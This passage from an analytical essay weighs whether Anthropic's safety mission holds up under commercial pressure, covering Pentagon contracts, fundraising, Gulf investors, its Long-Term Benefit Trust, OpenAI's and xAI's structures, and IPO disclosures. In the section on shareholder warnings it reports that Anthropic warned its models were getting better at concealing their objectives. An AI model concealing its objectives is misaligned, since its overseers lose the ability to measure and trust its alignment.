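The record only partly supports the hypothesis that Anthropic looks ordinary on military and state contracts. Anthropic was level with its rivals, or even ahead of them, in seeking the work, and it gave up most of its restrictions before the dispute began, but it was unusual in the terms it refused to sign. Counting the red lines in signed contracts would miss this, because the count would include OpenAI's weaker limits but not the contract Anthropic refused. If Anthropic later settled and returned to the Pentagon on "any lawful use" terms once the publicity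 had faded, its refusal in February 2026 would look more like a response to public attention than a fixed rule.

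## Capital raising and ownership in financial records

Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer, but pressure from its investors would be much harder to resist. The table compares its fundraising with that of OpenAI, xAI and Safe Superintelligence, based mostly on company announcements and press reports from the time.

| Developer | Early funding | Later funding | Valuation at the later date | Investors include |
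|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $124 million (May 2021) | Public offering of about $81 billion (November 2026) | About $1.75 trillion after a day's trading | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia |
| OpenAI | Pledges of $1 billion (December 2015) | Commitments of $122 billion (March 2026) | $852 billion | Microsoft, SoftBank, Amazon, Nvidia |
| xAI | $6 billion (May 2024) | $20 billion (January 2026) | About $230 billion | Valor, Fidelity, Nvidia, Qatar's state fund |
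| Safe Superintelligence | $1 billion (September 2024) | $2 billion (April 2025) | $32 billion | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, Alphabet, Nvidia |

The table shows that Anthropic raises money on the same scale as OpenAI, as the hypothesis predicts. It does not show which company was worth more at any one time, because the dates differ.

Anthropic's offering, at $83 a share, was the largest on record, according to the Associated Press. The company's filing allowed existing shareholders to sell some of the shares, so Anthropic probably did not receive all of the $81 billion raised. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had bought xAI in February 2026 and listed its shares in June. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expected OpenAI to follow in 2027.

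### Safe Superintelligence as a test case

Anthropic argues that safety work requires being at the frontier of AI development, and that only a company with customers can afford to be there. Safe Superintelligence agreed that it needed to be at the frontier, but not that it needed customers. When it launched in June 2024, it planned to sell nothing before building superintelligence, and said this business model would keep its work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

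Investors valued Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, at about $5 billion in September 2024 and $32 billion seven months later, though it had no revenue. A safety brand can therefore support a strategy very different from Anthropic's, at least for a while and with a founder as famous as Sutskever. Anthropic might have found such investors too if it had kept Claude for research after 2022.

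The $3 billion raised by Sutskever's company is about 2% of what Anthropic had raised by October 2026. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever argued that the real gap was smaller, because rivals use much of their computing power to serve customers and much of their money to pay product staff. He may be right, but nobody outside the company can check whether it has kept up, since it had released no model by then.

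Safe Superintelligence's strategy of going straight to superintelligence has also come under strain. Meta tried to buy the company in 2025 and then hired away its chief executive, Daniel Gross. Sutskever told Patel that he still favoured the strategy but might release something sooner, either because the work could take a long time or because people need to see powerful AI to prepare for it. Anthropic gives similar reasons for selling its models. If Safe Superintelligence does start selling products, that will be fairly good evidence that the pressure to sell does not come only from investors, because its investors had agreed to wait.

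### Gulf investors

In early 2024 the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its stake in Anthropic, which Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts at roughly 8%. CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers for national security reasons. A company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, then bought about $500 million of the $884 million of shares sold that March. Anthropic's refusal thus applied to Saudi Arabia but not to Abu Dhabi, which became a shareholder more than a year before the company's change of policy became public.

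That change became public in July 2025, when Wired published a message from Amodei to Anthropic's staff. He wrote that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, and admitted that this would probably enrich dictators. He called "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" a difficult principle to run a business on. He estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and said that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without that money.

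Amodei wanted the investors to have a financial stake and no other role. He continued to oppose building large AI data centres in the Gulf, because the host country could seize the hardware. He also saw that investors could gain influence without formal rights, since a company that hopes for more money next year has a reason to please them. He planned to find out how much Anthropic could raise without making concessions, and to refuse any the investors asked for.

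Qatar's state fund joined Anthropic's $13 billion round that September. In February 2026 MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, was one of several firms that co-led a $30 billion round. Anthropic has not disclosed any special rights for either investor.

The memo is unusually good evidence of motive because Amodei did not write it for the public. He expected critics to call the decision hypocritical, and he treated its moral downside as real, which a company with no mission would have had little reason to do in private, but he still gave priority to a place at the frontier. The memo fits the explanation that Anthropic's mission requires that place better than the explanation that the mission is for show. It also shows that this reasoning can be used to justify a decision despite a moral downside Amodei himself recognized.

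In hindsight, Anthropic may not have needed the money. Mowshowitz calculated from its October 2026 filing that it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Nobody could have known in July 2025 that revenue would grow so fast, but Anthropic could have reconsidered before February 2026.

OpenAI and xAI took Gulf money earlier than Anthropic and with fewer scruples. OpenAI took money from MGX in October 2024 and agreed the next year to build a large data centre in Abu Dhabi with G42, the sort of project that Amodei opposed. By the end of 2024, xAI's investors included MGX, the state funds of Qatar and Oman, and the Saudi prince Alwaleed bin Talal's Kingdom Holding. Humain, a Saudi state AI company, invested $3 billion in xAI in early 2026. As far as the public record shows, Anthropic has taken no money directly from the Saudi state. Safe Superintelligence named no Gulf state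 fund when it announced its first funding round.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, which gives their directors more freedom to refuse shareholders. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrated this with Musk's purchase of Twitter. Twitter's directors could hardly reject such a high offer, even if they thought Musk was the wrong owner, while directors of a benefit corporation could have weighed the public interest. The status allows directors to put the mission first but doesn't require it, so each company added a second body to choose its directors.

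At Anthropic this body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It holds a special class of share with no economic value, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The trustees choose their own successors, and in July 2026 they appointed Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank (Anthropic, 2026).

The trust's majority has been weaker in practice than on paper. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust had four of seven board seats in October, but one had been empty since a director resigned in May. That left the trust's three directors and three others (Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and an investors' representative), and the chief executive could break a tie. The trustees could have restored their majority by filling the seat, so they evidently saw no urgent need to outvote management.

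Anthropic's founders gained more power when it went public. Immediately before the offering, Anthropic planned to give a company owned by its seven founders a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, including the election of directors the trust does not choose. Most investors therefore have little say, and the large business partners mainly hold non-voting shares.

Shareholders can also overrule the trust. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explained that a large enough majority of shareholders could amend the trust arrangement without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would grow as AI became more powerful. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if they vote with the employees. Employees have a separate class of voting share, which they lose if they join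 a competitor. These rules protect the trust from outside investors much better than from the people who run Anthropic.

Apart from choosing directors, the trust has few direct powers over models. Anthropic must notify it before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, identified one decision that needs the trust's explicit approval. Both the board and the trust must approve the risk report if Anthropic's case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that its systems add little to the danger from other companies' models. Management decides in other cases. The veto is well placed because a company in a race will often be tempted to make that argument.

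There is no public record of the trust blocking a release, a contract or a funding round. Management may avoid proposing things the trustees would reject, but outsiders could not see this happening. Mowshowitz thought the trust looked well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety. Its appointments support his view, since they include a former head of Netflix and the serving chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and the newest trustee is an economist.

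Ordinary shareholders could do little if the trustees neglected their duties. Sharma notes that outside investors can enforce the trust agreement only if they hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and throughout any lawsuit. If half of Anthropic's shares carried such votes, 10% of that half would have been worth almost $90 billion after the first day of trading.

### OpenAI's foundation and xAI's lost status

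In October 2025 OpenAI replaced its capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation. Its nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft held about 27%. The change removed the limits on investors' returns, so profits that might once have gone to the nonprofit could now go to shareholders. In exchange, the foundation got a large stake that was easy to value.

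The foundation appoints and can remove all of the corporation's directors, and its safety committee can halt a release. Under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, directors must consider only the mission when they decide questions of safety and security. This duty is stricter than that of Anthropic's directors, who must balance the mission against shareholders' interests. However, the foundation and the corporation have mostly the same directors, so there may be nobody to object when the corporation goes too far.

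OpenAI had wanted to end the nonprofit's control but gave up that plan in May 2025 after talks with the two attorneys general, who could intervene because they supervise charities. No charity controls Anthropic, so it has no equivalent outside supervisor. OpenAI's protection may not last, though. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) expected the company to ask for changes to the agreement if its structure made a public offering difficult.

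OpenAI's old nonprofit board is also the only such body known to have acted against a chief executive. It dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered to hire him and any staff who followed, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. They had full legal power but failed because the company could not operate without its staff and its computing supplier. Anthropic's trustees would face the same problem if they dismissed a popular chief executive whose employees owned valuable shares.

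xAI started in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada and dropped the status by May 2024, the month it raised $6 billion. It made no announcement. CNBC found the change in state records more than a year later. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its founding mission.

| Structure | What it can block | Known use against management | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust | Board decisions, through its directors; some risk reports | None | Founders and employees together can overrule it |
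| OpenAI's foundation | Board decisions, through its directors; model releases, through its safety committee | None since 2025; the earlier board dismissed Altman in 2023 | OpenAI would need to renegotiate with two attorneys general |
| xAI's benefit status | Nothing by itself | None | xAI dropped it in 2024 |

### Warnings to shareholders

*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts that section at about 70,000 words, more than four times the length of Meta's. Length is poor evidence of conviction, because companies list risks partly so that shareholders cannot later sue them for hiding something, and the second-longest section in the comparison belonged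 to Quantinuum, a quantum computing company with no safety brand.

Nolan reported that Anthropic warned its models were getting better at concealing their objectives, which could make it harder for the company to measure whether they are aligned. Anthropic also said that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. If insurers cannot pay, victims would bear much of the cost and a company's investors would have too little financial reason to prevent the accident, which is a good argument for a mission that goes beyond shareholders' interests.

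The company also said explicitly that safety may reduce profit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports two such warnings in the prospectus. Safety measures may slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors and hurt its revenue, and the directors' duty to the public may conflict with the company's financial performance. As an example, Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training a new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. Such warnings take little effort to write, but they make it easier to sacrifice profit later because shareholders will have been told of the risk.

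For years, OpenAI advised investors in its capped-profit company to view their money "in the spirit of a donation" and told them that its duty to the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. This went further than Anthropic, which promises only to balance the two. But OpenAI later changed its structure to attract capital, so a strong warning to investors evidently does not bind a company for long.

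Anthropic's filing also contains a plan that is hard to reconcile with its safety framework. According to Mowshowitz, the company's core business plan is for AI to develop better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. The framework treats the same development as a danger that needs special precautions. In an amended filing a week later, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the framework's definition of dramatically accelerated progress (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Investors are therefore funding development that Anthropic has told the public it may need to slow down.

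### Financial pressure and the mission

The terms on which Anthropic raised money are better evidence of whether investors have captured its mission than the amount it raised. Critics can point to heavy fundraising as a sign of capture, and Anthropic can reply that frontier work is impossible without it, so both sides would expect a very large sum.

By November 2026, Anthropic had committed to buy or lease about $895 billion of computing and infrastructure, mostly over two decades. Its third-quarter results help explain why it commits so far ahead. It spent $5 billion on computing rented at short notice, which cost significantly more than computing under long contracts, and made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion. A frontier developer that refused long commitments would pay more for the same research.

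The commitments also make it harder to stop. Sharma suggests that boards calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. If the $895 billion in commitments were spread evenly over 20 years, it would come to about $45 billion a year, or $11 billion for 90 days, although the real payments will vary. Anthropic could pay that from the $131 billion it had in October even if all its revenue stopped, and it could keep selling existing models while a new one was delayed. Although a large reserve can threaten a safety mission, it can also protect one by covering the cost of a delay.

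Some of Anthropic's financing depends directly on growth. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of funding conditional on revenue targets. Anthropic redacted the targets, so outsiders cannot tell how long it could delay a release without missing one. The chip company Broadcom has also agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt instead of rent for chips. The debt carries 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the balance. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount, it would owe another $945 million after three months, whether or not it had released anything.

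Amazon, Google and Microsoft are investors in Anthropic and also hold contracts to supply it with $269 billion of computing (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*). Amazon has agreed to cap its stake at 12%. These limits on ownership and votes stop a supplier from dismissing Anthropic's management, but would not stop it from withholding money or chips.

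Anthropic's founders kept control of the company, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, treats their 50.1% of the vote as a central feature of the offering. The claim that investors have captured Anthropic is therefore too strong, at least as a description of who makes the decisions. Google DeepMind can draw on Google's profits instead of raising money from outsiders, yet it also competes hard and sells its models, so commercial pressure evidently does not depend on having venture investors.

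The necessity claim is also too strong. Anthropic needed a lot of capital, but it had spent little of what it raised, and it chose to expand on a scale that now requires rapid growth. Part of that growth would pay for good works. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new fund, subject to shareholders' approval, with another 2% at the board's discretion for every 50% rise in its value above a set level. At the share price after the first day of trading, 5% would be worth about $87 billion. The founders have also promised to give away 80% of their wealth.

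These gifts make it less likely that the founders are motivated by money. They don't change what Anthropic builds or when it releases its products, and they give even an unselfish founder a reason to want a higher share price.

In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's duty to the public might lead some investors to discount its shares. The shares showed little sign of such a discount in November, when they closed 17% above the offer price on their first day. Buyers may have thought that safety would help the business, or that Anthropic would rarely let it limit the business.
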